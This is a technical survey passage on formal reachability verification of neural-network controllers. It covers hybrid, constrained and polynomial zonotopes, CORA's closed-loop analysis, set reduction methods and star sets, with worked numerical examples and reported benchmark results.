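Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only discrete values. A solver usually starts by letting the binary factors range over [−1, 1]. If the equations still have no solution, the set is empty. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary factor at −1 and then at 1, and treats each case in the same way. This is the same branching as splitting a set at unstable neurons, except that the solver does it. One linear program can rule out many combinations of binary values at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of binary factors.

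The solver can rule out more combinations early when the linear version is tighter. Ortiz and colleagues choose one input range [−a, a] that is wide enough for every neuron. This avoids computing separate bounds, but it gives even stable neurons a binary factor and makes the triangles larger. At input 0, the triangle for [−1, 1] allows outputs up to 0.5, while the triangle for [−10, 10] allows outputs up to 5. The final answer is exact in either case, but the solver may need many more branches when the triangles are larger. Zhang and Xu compute bounds for each neuron and add binary factors only for the unstable ones, but computing those bounds also requires solving mixed-integer programs.

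A single hybrid zonotope can represent two disjoint squares, which Zhang and Xu used as the initial set for a double integrator. Their hybrid zonotope method computed the exact reachable sets over two steps in 0.146 seconds, compared with 0.312 seconds for their earlier method with separate constrained zonotopes. Checking the result against a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds with mixed-integer programs and 0.063 seconds with many separate linear programs. The two checks used different commercial solvers, which may explain part of the difference.

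They also computed one step of a model of lateral vehicle dynamics with four states:

| Method | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid zonotope, exact | 0.062 s | 0 |
| Hybrid zonotope with binary factors relaxed | 0.079 s | 0.08 |
| Constrained zonotopes, exact with splitting | 0.110 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangles | 0.047 s | 0.20 |

Relaxing the binary factors turns the hybrid zonotope into a constrained zonotope, so later checks need only linear programs. In this one-step test, the relaxation took longer than the exact method because the code computes the exact set before relaxing it. Any benefit would have to come in later steps.

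Zhang and Xu state that relaxing all the binary factors gives the smallest convex set containing the reachable set. This holds for a union of two constrained zonotopes, but it can fail after several cuts. The earlier example of two neurons that share the input x from [−1, 1], and so always have equal outputs, shows this. After the program applies only the first ReLU, the pairs of first output and second input form a bent line from (0, −1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). Relaxing the binary factor fills in the triangle between these points, which contains (½, 0). The second ReLU leaves that point unchanged, so it is in the relaxed output set. But the smallest convex set containing the true outputs is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which does not include that point. The relaxed set is still a valid enclosure.

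These experiments are too small to show how the methods scale. A controller with 20 neurons would add 1,000 binary factors over the 50 control periods of the cruise-control benchmark, compared with 60 in the largest closed-loop example here. The solver might still rule out most combinations quickly, since only eight survived in that example, but neither paper tests a problem that long.

Neither paper verifies a controller with a nonlinear plant. Their plants are linear and discrete-time, with at most four states, and the longest test covers five steps. Zhang and Xu suggest enclosing nonlinear dynamics between piecewise linear bounds. The reachable set would then be an enclosure again, and the pieces could require more binary factors. Constrained polynomial zonotopes could handle polynomial dynamics directly, but Kochdumper and Althoff, like Gheorghe and colleagues, test them only on individual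 set operations, without a neural network or a control loop.

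## How does CORA verify a network and a closed loop?

CORA verifies a closed loop with the algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues, which passes a polynomial zonotope through the network and the plant in turn. CORA uses constrained zonotopes mainly for other tasks, such as finding where a system switches between different dynamics or verifying a network on its own.

### One control period

Consider a one-state plant, x′ = u + 0.1x², and a controller that computes u = −0.5x once per second. The state starts in [−1, 1], which the program stores as x = α. Each control period follows the sequence from the first section. The network maps the state set to the input set u = −0.5α, though a real network would also add approximation errors. The program joins the two sets into one set of pairs (x, u), here α(1, −0.5). It then treats the input as an extra state with u′ = 0, runs the plant analysis on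 the pairs, and removes u from the result.

The extra state is needed because CORA's plant algorithms let an ordinary uncertain input take any value in its set at any time. Without the extra state, they would include inputs that change during the period and inputs that the controller computes only for other states.

The join has to keep the factor α in both coordinates. Without the term 0.1x², this is the example from the first section, where x + u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] with a shared factor and in [−1.5, 1.5] with separate ones. With the term, the next state is roughly 0.5α + 0.1α², which ranges over [−0.4, 0.6], while separate factors would give [−1.4, 1.6].

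Kochdumper and colleagues' program can match the generators without searching for them. When a set passes through a quadratic fit, the program keeps the old products of factors at the front of the list and appends the new ones, so the input set's list begins with the same products as the state set's list. The program stacks the matching generators and pads the remaining ones with zeros in the state coordinates.

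It treats independent generators in the same way, so part of their effect on the input stays linked to the state. Suppose earlier errors have made the state α + 0.2β, and a linear fit gives the input −0.5α − 0.1β + 0.05γ, where γ is a new error. The join produces the generator β(0.2, −0.1), so x + u is 0.5α + 0.1β + 0.05γ and extends 0.65 on either side of zero. With separate factors for the two β terms, it would extend 0.85. Order reduction can break these links because it replaces generators with new ones.

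Removing u at the end of the period does not remove α, so the link to the initial states can last for many periods.

### Conservative polynomialization

The algorithm works with any method that encloses the reachable states of a nonlinear plant. Kochdumper and colleagues chose conservative polynomialization because it works especially well with polynomial zonotopes, which Althoff introduced along with it. The method divides the control period into shorter time steps of length r and does the following in each one.

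**Replacing the plant's equations.** CORA replaces the right-hand side of the plant's equations with a Taylor polynomial, usually quadratic, and a bound on the remainder. It expands around an estimate of where the set's centre will be halfway through the step, which it finds by following the plant's derivative at the current centre for a time of r/2. In the example, the centre and the derivative are both zero, so the expansion point is zero. The plant is already quadratic, so the polynomial is exact. For plants with sines and cosines, such as the car, CORA bounds the remainder by enclosing the states in a box and bounding the third derivatives over it with interval arithmetic.

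**Bounding the movement within the step.** The program next bounds how much the quadratic term 0.1x² can change during the step. This change depends on how far x moves, which in turn depends on the quadratic term, so the program starts by assuming a range for the term. It treats the rest of the plant as linear and computes all the states that the plant could reach during the step under this assumption. From these states, it recomputes the range of the quadratic term. If the new range lies inside the assumed one, the assumption was valid, because a trajectory would have to leave the computed states before its quadratic term could leave the assumed range. Otherwise, the program enlarges the new range and repeats the computation with it.

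For one step of a full second, and with ranges enlarged by a factor of 1.5, the example needs three rounds:

| Round | Assumed range of 0.1x² | States during the step | Recomputed range of 0.1x² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | [−1.50, 1.50] | [0, 0.23] |
| 2 | [−0.06, 0.28] | [−1.56, 1.78] | [0, 0.32] |
| 3 | [−0.08, 0.40] | [−1.58, 1.90] | [0, 0.36] |

The real states never leave [−1, 1]. The computed set is much wider because the program adds every possible movement to every starting state, even though states near 1 move down and states near −1 move up. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the movements are smaller, and the set for the first step is only about [−1.05, 1.06]. The program does not pass this set on to the next step, so its looseness affects later sets only through the error bound. The looseness also affects safety checks, which have to cover the times between steps.

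**Computing the set at the end of the step.** The program splits the quadratic term into its value at the start of the step and its change since then. The starting value is a polynomial in the state's own factors, so the program can keep it. The next state lies in

e^(Ar)x + Γ(r)q(x) + W.

Here x is the state at the start of the step, including the control input, and A is the matrix of the linear terms. The vector q(x) contains the constant and quadratic terms at the start, and Γ(r) is the integral of e^(As) for s from 0 to r. The set W covers the changes in the quadratic terms, the Taylor remainder and any disturbance. The first two parts depend on the same factors, so the program combines them by exact addition.

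With a step of one second, these two parts give 0.5α + 0.1α² in the example. If the state moves by Δ during the step, the quadratic term changes by 0.1(2xΔ + Δ²). In the third round of the table, Δ lies between −0.58 and 0.90, so W is about [−0.18, 0.26]. W has to cover the difference between the polynomial and the true end state. For a state that starts at −1, the polynomial gives −0.4, but the true value is about −0.45.

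The advantage over linearization appears when the steps are short. A method that linearizes the plant keeps only the linear part, so it has to treat the whole quadratic term as an error. The next table shows the width of the error interval each method adds to x in the first step of the example.

| Time step | Linearization | Conservative polynomialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 0.36 | 0.44 |
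| 0.1 s | 0.011 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 s | 0.0010 | 0.000025 |

Making the step ten times shorter divides the linearization error per step by about ten, but it also takes ten times as many steps, so the total error over the control period barely falls. With polynomialization, the error per step falls by a factor of about 100, because the state has less time to move and the change has less time to act, so the total falls by a factor of about ten. Althoff's main point is that W becomes small for short steps, no matter how large the state set is. For the one-second step, polynomialization is slightly worse than linearization, because the state can move almost as far as half the width of the set.

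CORA offers both methods. For strongly nonlinear plants, Althoff and colleagues recommend polynomialization with polynomial zonotopes.

### Setting up the system

The user describes a closed loop in CORA by supplying the plant, the network and the control period. CORA feeds the network's outputs into the plant's first inputs and treats any remaining inputs as uncertain. In the unicycle benchmark from the 2026 competition, the network has two outputs and the plant has a bounded disturbance, so the disturbance would have to be the plant's third input.

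The user also has to model any scaling between network and plant. In the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the unicycle's inputs are the network outputs minus 20, and two of the controllers for TORA, the spring-mounted cart, have outputs that must be multiplied by 11. The cruise controller's inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, rather than the six plant states. These are all constants or linear functions of the states, so the user can compute them in an extra linear layer in front of the network, which adds no error and keeps the shared factors intact. If the user makes a mistake in the scaling or the inputs, CORA's proof will apply to a different controller.

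Most other settings trade precision for computation time:

- **Time step.** It can differ from the control period. Shorter steps reduce the plant error but take longer.
- **Taylor order.** Althoff and colleagues recommend 2 or 3. An order of 3 keeps the quadratic terms and bounds the cubic remainder.
- **Remainder bounds.** The default is interval arithmetic, and Taylor models are among the alternatives. Bounding the remainder often takes more time than any other part of the plant analysis, and loose bounds can make the reachable set grow out of control.
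- **Network fit.** The user chooses between regression, Taylor expansion and a method labelled "singh", after the first author of the linear fit for plain zonotopes.
- **Size limits.** The user sets how many generators the sets may have in the network and in the plant before CORA simplifies them.

CORA also has adaptive versions of both plant methods, which choose the plant settings automatically. In the competition, however, the CORA team tuned the parameters for every benchmark to balance precision and time. Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's verification process as fully automatic for most benchmarks, but this applies only after someone has found suitable settings. A user with a new system would have to find them first, and the competition results do not show how long that takes.

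### Checking the specification

The simplest specifications are an unsafe set, which the reachable set must not touch, and a safe set, which it must stay inside. The user can limit either to a time interval. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. The user could specify the obstacle as an unsafe set for the whole run and the goal as a safe set for the final time.

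The cruise-control specification requires the distance between the cars to be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the speed of the car behind. This can be written as

x_lead − x_ego − 1.4v_ego ≥ 10,

where x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the two cars and v_ego is the speed of the car behind. The left side is a linear function of the states, so the safe set is a half-space. At the start, the left side exceeds the limit by at least 26.7 metres. To prove safety, the program has to show that this margin stays nonnegative for five seconds. As with the outputs of the digit classifier, it should combine the terms before bounding them.

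For more complicated requirements, CORA accepts signal temporal logic formulas, which can express conditions such as "reach this region within five seconds" or "stay below this limit until that event". The user can also write a function that receives the reachable set and returns true or false. Despite its name, an "invariant" specification requires only that the reachable set still touches the given set. To prove that the system stays inside, the user needs a safe set instead.

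CORA stops the analysis as soon as the enclosure violates a specification, even if the system itself does not. The containment test adds further uncertainty because it can fail to detect that one set lies inside another. In older versions, "false" could mean either that the set was not contained or that the test was inconclusive. The 2026 version also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases.

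### Simulating before proving

Trying to prove that an unsafe controller is safe wastes time, so the CORA team begins most benchmarks with random simulations, as Sasaki and colleagues report. If every simulated run satisfies the specification, CORA tries to prove that it holds for the whole initial set.

A simulated run that violates the specification does not yet prove that the system is unsafe. Simulations contain numerical errors, so a run that crosses the limit by a tiny amount might stay within it in reality. CORA therefore repeats the violating run with reachability analysis. If the whole enclosure of this run lies outside the safe set at some time, the real trajectory must be outside too. This is usually much easier to prove than safety, because the analysis can start from a single state, which keeps the sets and the approximation errors small.

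The result is "unknown" if no simulation finds a violation and the enclosure is too loose for a proof. This happened with a spacecraft-docking benchmark, where the simulations looked stable but the enclosure grew rapidly. The spacecraft's equations are linear, so the growth must come from approximating the network or simplifying the sets, and better polynomials for the plant would not help.

### When the program splits a set

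During the plant analysis, CORA can split the current state set if the error bound exceeds a limit that the user sets for each state. By default there is no limit, so CORA does not split for this reason. After a split, CORA analyses the parts separately, and the user can have it discard parts that other parts already cover.

The program can instead split the initial set before the analysis. Sasaki and colleagues mention recursive splitting for only one closed-loop benchmark, the navigation task with the standard controller. This task suits splitting fairly well because only two of its four states, the position coordinates, vary at the start. Halving both ranges gives four parts, each of which passes through the network 30 times in six seconds. If all four states varied, halving each range would give 16 parts.

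For the CartPole benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, the CORA team instead shrank the initial set by reducing the range of each of the four states to 40% of its published width. The proof therefore covers only 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the whole original set with boxes of this size would take 81 runs if the boxes form a regular grid.

Another way to avoid splitting is to train a controller that is easier to verify. CORA can include the size of the network's output set in the training loss, which favours networks whose outputs vary little when the inputs vary. In the navigation task, a controller trained on sets of inputs rather than single points was much easier to verify than the standard one.

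### Where constrained zonotopes enter

CORA uses constrained zonotopes for hybrid systems, whose dynamics change when the state reaches a guard. One of its methods converts the reachable sets to constrained zonotopes, intersects them exactly with a guard that has flat faces, and encloses all the intersections in rotated boxes. The analysis continues from these boxes, so it loses both the exact intersections and the curved shape of the original sets.

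According to Althoff and colleagues, a hybrid system can use any of CORA's continuous system types between switches, including neural network control systems. The guard method might therefore apply to a closed loop with a network, but neither of their two worked examples, a bouncing ball and a powertrain, includes one. CORA also has constrained-zonotope methods for estimating the state of discrete-time systems from measurements. These methods give results only after the measurement, so Althoff and colleagues do not list them as ready for use in control.

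For open-loop verification, CORA can pass a constrained zonotope through a network as an input set. Its verification function uses the refinement by Koller and colleagues, which turns a condition on unsafe outputs into a constraint on the input factors. The function takes a box of inputs and a list of linear inequalities for the outputs. It returns true if it finds a proof, false and a counterexample if it finds one, and an empty result if it finds neither.

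CORA first applies a fast test to the output zonotope. The unsafe set consists of all outputs that satisfy several linear inequalities at once, so CORA checks, for each inequality, whether any point in the zonotope satisfies it. If no point satisfies one of the inequalities, no output is unsafe. Because the test checks each inequality separately, it can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Suppose the outputs are (1 + α)/2 and (1 − α)/2, and the unsafe set requires both to be at least 0.6. Either output can reach 0.6, so the test is inconclusive. Written as constraints on the factor α, however, the two conditions are α ≥ 0.2 and α ≤ −0.2, which cannot both hold. The constrained input set is therefore empty, and the network is safe.

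If the test fails, the program looks for a counterexample. It finds the factors that push the output zonotope furthest into the unsafe region, converts them into an input and runs the network on it. In the example from Koller and colleagues, the output is 1 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ and values of at least 1.5 are unsafe. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1 gives 2, and the network does return 2 for the matching input, so this is a real counterexample. The formula in the paper has the wrong sign and would choose α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1, which gives 0, the output furthest from the unsafe values. This error could make the search less effective but not produce a false result, because the program always runs the network on the candidate. If it finds no counterexample, the program splits the inputs or neurons, refines the resulting sets and continues.

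*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses constrained zonotopes, and it trains and verifies a network at the same time. The network represents a barrier certificate rather than a controller. A barrier certificate is a function whose values show that no trajectory from the initial states can reach the unsafe ones.

The chapters by Althoff and colleagues on neural networks and neural network control systems do not describe a closed-loop analysis that carries constrained zonotopes from one control period to the next, and neither does the description of CORA by Sasaki and colleagues. For the competition, polynomial zonotopes are the only set representation named for CORA's network analysis.

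The refinement idea could in principle extend to closed loops if the program reran the whole analysis from a smaller initial set. In the example at the start of this section, the state after one second is 0.5α + 0.1α² plus an error of at most 0.26. The enclosure reaches 0.86, so the proof fails if states of 0.8 or more are unsafe. But the state can reach 0.8 only if 0.5α + 0.1α² is at least 0.54, which requires α to be above 0.91. The program could discard all other initial states and repeat the computation for [0.91, 1]. From there the state only falls, and it ends below 0.65, so the system is safe. In larger systems, the condition would be a polynomial inequality in many factors. The program would have to replace it with a looser linear one or work with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are harder to test for emptiness.

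## How are the growing sets reduced, and what is lost?

A quadratic fit multiplies the generators of a polynomial zonotope with each other, and a triangle relaxation adds factors and equations to a constrained zonotope. Within a few layers or control periods, either representation can become too large to compute with. A program therefore keeps replacing the current set with a simpler one that contains it. The new set is usually larger. In a closed loop, it may also no longer pair each state with its own control input, which often does more damage than the increase in size.

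### How fast polynomial zonotopes grow

A quadratic map turns h dependent generators into h + h(h + 1)/2, because it keeps the originals and multiplies each one by itself and by every other. It turns q independent generators into q + hq + q(q + 1)/2. These are the originals, their products with the dependent generators, and their products with themselves and each other. The layer then adds one error generator for each neuron it approximates.

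Take a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and suppose that every neuron needs a quadratic fit. If the program never simplifies the set, it grows like this:

| Set | Dependent generators | Different products among them | Independent generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| After layer 2 | 20 | 14 | 1,625 |
| After layer 3 | 230 | 44 | 1,355,300 |

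Each generator has 50 coordinates, so the last set takes up more than half a gigabyte. A fourth layer would produce about 920 billion generators.

About 97% of the independent generators after layer 3 are products of two earlier independent generators, so they mostly represent one error multiplied by another. If the independent generators extend a neuron's input range by r on either side, and the quadratic fit has leading coefficient a₁, the products extend the output range by at most |a₁|r² on either side, however many there are. For r = 0.1 and a₁ = 0.25, that is 0.0025. A program can therefore replace a million of these generators with a few dozen and add very little to the range of any neuron.

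### Merging and reducing generators

Merging generators that have the same product of factors loses nothing. Kochdumper and Althoff find such generators by sorting the columns of the exponent matrix, which puts equal columns next to each other. In the example, merging cuts the 230 dependent generators to 44, but it does not reduce the number of independent generators, whose factors all differ.

The program should merge like terms before it reduces the set. For example, 0.6α² and −0.55α² add up to 0.05α², which has a range of width 0.05. If a reduction first gives each term its own factor, the terms can no longer cancel, and the width is 1.15.

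To reduce a set, Kochdumper and Althoff keep the longest generators unchanged, whether dependent or independent. They enclose the rest in a zonotope by replacing each product of factors with a new independent factor, and then enclose that zonotope in one with only n generators, where n is the dimension. The user sets the size of the result through its order, the number of stored vectors divided by n. For a layer of 50 neurons and order 10, the program stores 500 vectors: the centre, the 449 longest generators and 50 new ones. The next quadratic map would still turn these 499 generators into about 125,000, compared with about 5,000 if the order were 2.

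Making a dependent generator independent can enlarge the set, as the arc (α, α²) shows. If the program makes the second generator independent, it replaces α² with 0.5 + 0.5β. The second coordinate then no longer depends on the first, and the arc becomes the box [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which has area 2, compared with 4/3 for the arc's convex hull.

Sorting generators by length is meant to keep such losses small. For the flatter arc (α, 0.1α²), the box is only 0.1 high. But length is a crude guide to importance, because a large weight in the next layer can magnify a short generator. If a later neuron multiplies the second coordinate by 20, the height of the box that replaced the arc grows to 2.

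The program can reduce the independent part with any reduction method for ordinary zonotopes. The simplest one encloses the generators in a box by adding up their absolute values in each coordinate. The choice of method can greatly affect the size of the enclosure. The zonotope with generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0.2, 0) has area 9.6, and the box around it has area 17.6. Because (0.2, 0) is 0.1 times the sum of the other two generators, a better method drops it and lengthens the other two by 10%, which gives area 9.68.

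### Turning independent generators back into dependent ones

Reduction only moves generators from the dependent part to the independent part, and the errors of the network and the plant also enter the independent part. Over many steps, the independent part therefore makes up a growing share of the set. This makes later sets looser, because the quadratic map treats independent factors only approximately.

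Kochdumper and Althoff counter this by restructuring the set. The program reduces the independent part to n generators and then relabels their factors as dependent. Relabeling doesn't change the set, so all the loss comes from the reduction. From then on, the quadratic map is exact for these factors too, as in the earlier example of squaring 1 + α₁ + 0.5β.

A tighter set does not always give tighter bounds. The interval rule gives [−3, 6.25] for that square with or without restructuring. Restructuring tightens the bounds later, when terms with the same factor cancel or the program splits the factor's range.

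Restructuring also adds n factors each time, and more dependent factors mean more products to store. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore limit the number of factors. With 12 states, 12 initial factors and a limit of 50, the program can restructure three times before it has to remove any factors. It removes independent factors first and, if that is not enough, encloses the generators of some dependent factors in a zonotope, which can remove the link between the current state and the initial state.

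### Linear fits in later layers

A program can also create fewer generators by using linear fits. A linear fit rescales the existing generators and adds one error generator per approximated neuron, but it adds no products of generators. If the three-layer network uses a quadratic fit in the first layer and linear fits in the other two, it ends with 5 dependent and 150 independent generators, instead of 230 and 1,355,300.

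For the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic fits in two of the six layers and linear fits in the other four. With five inputs, and assuming that all neurons are unstable, the two quadratic layers produce 230 dependent and 2,375 independent generators. The four linear layers add only 200 more. A third quadratic layer alone would have produced over three million.

A linear fit usually gives a wider error band at each neuron, but it keeps every factor that reaches the layer, so terms can still cancel at later neurons.

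### Relaxing exponents

Replacing α³ with an independent variable preserves only its range. But α³ stays close to α on [−1, 1], and Ladner and Althoff (2024) use this in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications* to simplify the products before reducing the set.

If the program replaces α³ with an independent factor, it encloses the curve (α, α³) in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], which has area 4. If it replaces α³ with α instead, the error is at most 0.385, and the enclosure is α(1, 1) + β(0, 0.385). This is a narrow band along the diagonal with area 1.54, in which a large α still means a large second coordinate. Replacing α³ with 0.75α would reduce the maximum error to 0.25 and the area to 1. The published rule only changes the exponent, without this scaling, so that the program can merge the generator with an existing one.

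Ladner and Althoff show the effect on the set

(2, 2) + α₁α₂⁴(1, 2) + α₁α₂²(−1, 3).

In the first coordinate, the two terms nearly cancel, and the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. The enclosing zonotope gives each product its own factor, so it allows [0, 4]. Relaxation replaces α₂⁴ with α₂², which is off by at most 0.25, and merges the generators:

(2, 2) + α₁α₂²(0, 5) + β(0.25, 0.5).

The first coordinate now has exactly the range [1.75, 2.25]. The range of the second grows slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5]. The zonotope around the relaxed set has area 5, compared with 20 for the zonotope around the original.

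To decide which products to merge, the program builds a graph with one node for each dependent generator. An edge connects two nodes if their products differ in the exponent of only one factor, and it points from the higher exponent to the lower. The two exponents must both be even or both be odd, unless the lower one is zero. The user can also forbid relaxation below a chosen exponent. For each node, the program keeps only the edge with the smallest error, then merges along the remaining edges. With 1 as the lowest exponent, α⁵ can become α³ and then α, but α² stays as it is, so the method cannot flatten the arc (α, α²).

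Each merge removes one dependent generator but adds one independent generator for the error. Relaxation therefore does not reduce the total number of generators, but it prepares the set for a later reduction step that does.

The printed formula has a sign error for products with only even exponents. Replacing α⁴ with α² makes the term too large by up to 0.25, so the program has to shift the centre back by 0.125 times the generator, but the formula shifts it forward. For the set (α, α² + α⁴) at α² = ½, the formula gives second coordinates between 1 and 1.25, which excludes the true value of 0.75. A program that used the printed formula could therefore miss reachable states.

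Ladner and Althoff tested the method on one image of a handwritten digit, with a perturbation too large for plain zonotopes to prove the label. They replaced the network with a smaller one that has proven error bounds, and then refined the polynomials three times.

| Method | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zonotope | 0.05 s | Unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.16 s | Unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope, output set split repeatedly | 23.22 s | Proven |
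| Polynomial zonotope with relaxed exponents | 0.27 s | Proven |

The second and third rows show that the polynomial zonotope was already tight enough for a proof. The looseness came from the final check, which used a cruder enclosure unless the program split the set.

A broader test used random sigmoid and ReLU networks of 12 kinds, with 50 repetitions each. Ladner and Althoff reduced each output set with and without relaxing it first. Relaxation gave tighter enclosures on average for every kind of network. It reduced the area of the enclosing zonotope, measured in the two most important directions, by 15% to 81%. For the largest ReLU networks, with ten outputs, the enclosing box had 0.0004 times the volume it had without relaxation. Because the reduction multiplies across ten dimensions, this corresponds to sides about half as long.

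Splitting still gave tighter enclosures in most cases. For ReLU networks, the zonotopes from relaxation had two to five times the area of the enclosure from repeated splitting. For the largest sigmoid networks, relaxation gave the tighter enclosure, with less than a third of the area. All of these tests are open-loop. The method should suit closed loops, where splitting takes more computation, but Ladner and Althoff do not test it there.

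### Removing equations from a constrained zonotope

Constrained zonotopes can gain both generators and equations, and how many they gain depends on how the program handles a nonlinear plant. Rego and colleagues describe one method that uses bounds on the first derivatives and another that uses a Taylor expansion with bounds on the second derivatives. Starting from a two-dimensional set with 20 generators and 5 equations, and without disturbances, the first-derivative method produces at most 24 generators and 5 equations in one step. The Taylor method produces 254 generators and 25 equations in one step, and 32,897 generators and 375 equations after the next.

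To remove an equation, a program solves it for one factor, substitutes the result everywhere, and drops the requirement that this factor lie between −1 and 1. This removes one equation and one generator. Dropping the requirement is the only step that can enlarge the set. If the equation is α₁ = 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₃, then α₁ lies between −1 and 1 whenever α₂ and α₃ do, so removing the equation loses nothing.

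Removing a variable usually enlarges the set. For example, the half of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] where α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 is a triangle with area 2, and the equation α₁ + α₂ = 1 + α₃ describes the cut. Removing α₃ leaves the whole square, with area 4. Removing α₁ instead gives a parallelogram, also with area 4. No zonotope that contains the triangle is smaller, because every convex set that is symmetric about a point and contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area.

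Rescaling the factors before dropping the equation can prevent a much larger loss. Suppose the cut is α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, which leaves a triangle with area ½. Dropping the equation again gives the whole square, which has eight times the triangle's area. But the equation implies that α₁ and α₂ both lie between 0 and 1. If the program first writes α₁ = 0.5 + 0.5α₁′ and α₂ = 0.5 + 0.5α₂′, with the new factors between −1 and 1, it can drop the equation and get a square with area 1.

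Rego and colleagues follow the reduction method of Scott and colleagues, which also combines the equations before each rescaling. This can give tighter limits. Alone, each of the equations α₁ + α₂ = 0.5 and α₁ − α₂ = 0.5 limits α₁ only to [−0.5, 1], but adding them gives α₁ = 0.5. If the program removes all the equations this way, it is left with an ordinary zonotope, which it can bound without linear programs.

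Removing generators is less direct, because each factor appears both in the points and in the equations. One method stacks each generator on top of its column in the matrix A and reduces these longer vectors like the generators of an ordinary zonotope. For a two-dimensional set with 25 equations, the vectors have length 27, so even the coarsest reduction usually leaves 27 generators, compared with 7 for a set with 5 equations. This is a good reason to remove equations before generators, as Rego and colleagues do.

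The reduction itself can require a lot of computation. If the numbers of generators, equations, inputs and measurements all grow in proportion to the dimension n, the worst-case complexity of one estimation step is O(n⁵) with the first method and O(n⁸) with the Taylor method. The eighth power comes from the reduction, and it means that doubling the dimension can multiply the computation by 256.

### Making the equations sparse instead

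The sparse method of Robbins and colleagues gives each new state its own factors within known limits on the state. It does not reduce the number of generators or equations, and it describes exactly the same set as the standard method, so nothing is lost.

For a linear plant with two states and one input, where the initial set and the limits are boxes, the standard and sparse methods both produce 152 generators and 100 equations after 50 steps. The standard constraint matrix has up to 2,850 nonzero entries, and the sparse one has at most 400. The number of unknowns still grows with every step, so Robbins and colleagues present their method as a complement to reduction.

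It might also suit Zhang and Xu's loop, in which each new state combines all earlier factors. The known limits could be any box that the program has already shown to contain the next states. Nobody in the work described here has tried this with a neural network.

### Why lost dependencies can cost more than lost volume

The plant from the first section shows the two kinds of loss separately. Its state x starts in [−1, 1] and becomes x + u each period, with u = −x/2. In one case, the program makes the input set 20% too wide but keeps the shared factors. In the other, it encloses the input range exactly but gives it a new factor.

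| Treatment of the input set | Input in the first period | Next state | Reach on either side of zero after ten periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reduction | −0.5α | 0.5α | 0.001 |
| 20% wider, shared factor kept | −0.5α + 0.1β | 0.5α + 0.1β | 0.006 |
| Same range, new factor | −0.5β | α − 0.5β | 58 |

The last reduction does not enlarge the input set. A program that compared reductions only by volume would choose it, even though it makes a stable loop appear to diverge.

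The timing of a reduction therefore matters as much as the method. Suppose the state is 0.9α + 0.06β₁ + 0.04β₂. If the program combines the last two terms into 0.1β before it evaluates the controller, the input is −0.45α − 0.05β. The state and input still share both factors, and the next state has the correct range, from −0.5 to 0.5. If the program evaluates the controller first and then combines the small terms only in the input, it replaces them with a new factor that the state doesn't share, and the computed range grows to −0.6 to 0.6.

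This suggests the following order for a control period with polynomial zonotopes:

1. Reduce the state set before it enters the network, and restructure it if the independent part has become large.
2. In each layer, merge equal products, relax exponents if useful, and reduce the set before the next quadratic map. Use linear fits where the list would otherwise grow too long.
3. Join states and inputs through the factors they still share.
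4. In each time step of the plant, add the parts that depend on the same state by exact addition, then add the errors and reduce the combined set of states and inputs.

The program has to reduce sets inside a large network, and some of these reductions will break links to the state. Keeping the longest generators helps, because the strongest links usually belong to long generators.

The same concern applies to constrained zonotopes. In the earlier example with u = −ReLU(x), two equations tie the neuron's output to its input, and the next state lies exactly in [−1, 0]. If the program deletes both equations, input and output become unrelated, and the next state appears to lie in [−2, 1]. If it first solves the triangle's upper-edge equation for the output's factor and substitutes the result, it recovers the plain zonotope around the ReLU, which still links output to input and gives [−1, 0.5]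 for the next state.

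## How do these sets compare with stars and Taylor models in tightness and cost?

Many closed-loop tools use star sets or Taylor models instead of constrained or polynomial zonotopes. Bounded star sets and constrained zonotopes describe the same shapes, and a Taylor model is almost a polynomial zonotope. The tools differ more in how they enclose activation functions, how they store errors and how often they split the initial set than in the sets they use.

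### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

A star set consists of all points

c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, with Ca ≤ d,

where c is the centre, the vectors v are the basis vectors and a is the list of coefficients. Each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, is one linear inequality. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* explains, a linear map changes only the centre and the basis vectors, while a cut at a ReLU neuron only adds inequalities.

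Every constrained zonotope is a star set. Its factors are the star's coefficients, the limits −1 and 1 give two inequalities per factor, and each equation becomes a pair of opposite inequalities. Converting a bounded star set into a constrained zonotope takes two linear programs per coefficient to find its range, which is then rescaled to [−1, 1]. Each remaining inequality becomes an equation with a slack factor.

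For example, the points (a₁, a₂) with a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 form a triangle. Both coefficients range over [0, 1], so the program substitutes a₁ = 0.5 + 0.5α₁ and a₂ = 0.5 + 0.5α₂. Their sum also lies in [0, 1], so the program sets it equal to 0.5 + 0.5α₃, which gives α₁ + α₂ − α₃ = −1. Three factors and one equation now describe the same triangle as the original two coefficients and three inequalities.

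*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) adds one coefficient to the star set for each unstable ReLU neuron and encloses the neuron's graph in the triangle described in the section on constrained zonotopes. Star sets and constrained zonotopes therefore enclose a ReLU network's outputs equally tightly when they use the same neuron bounds.

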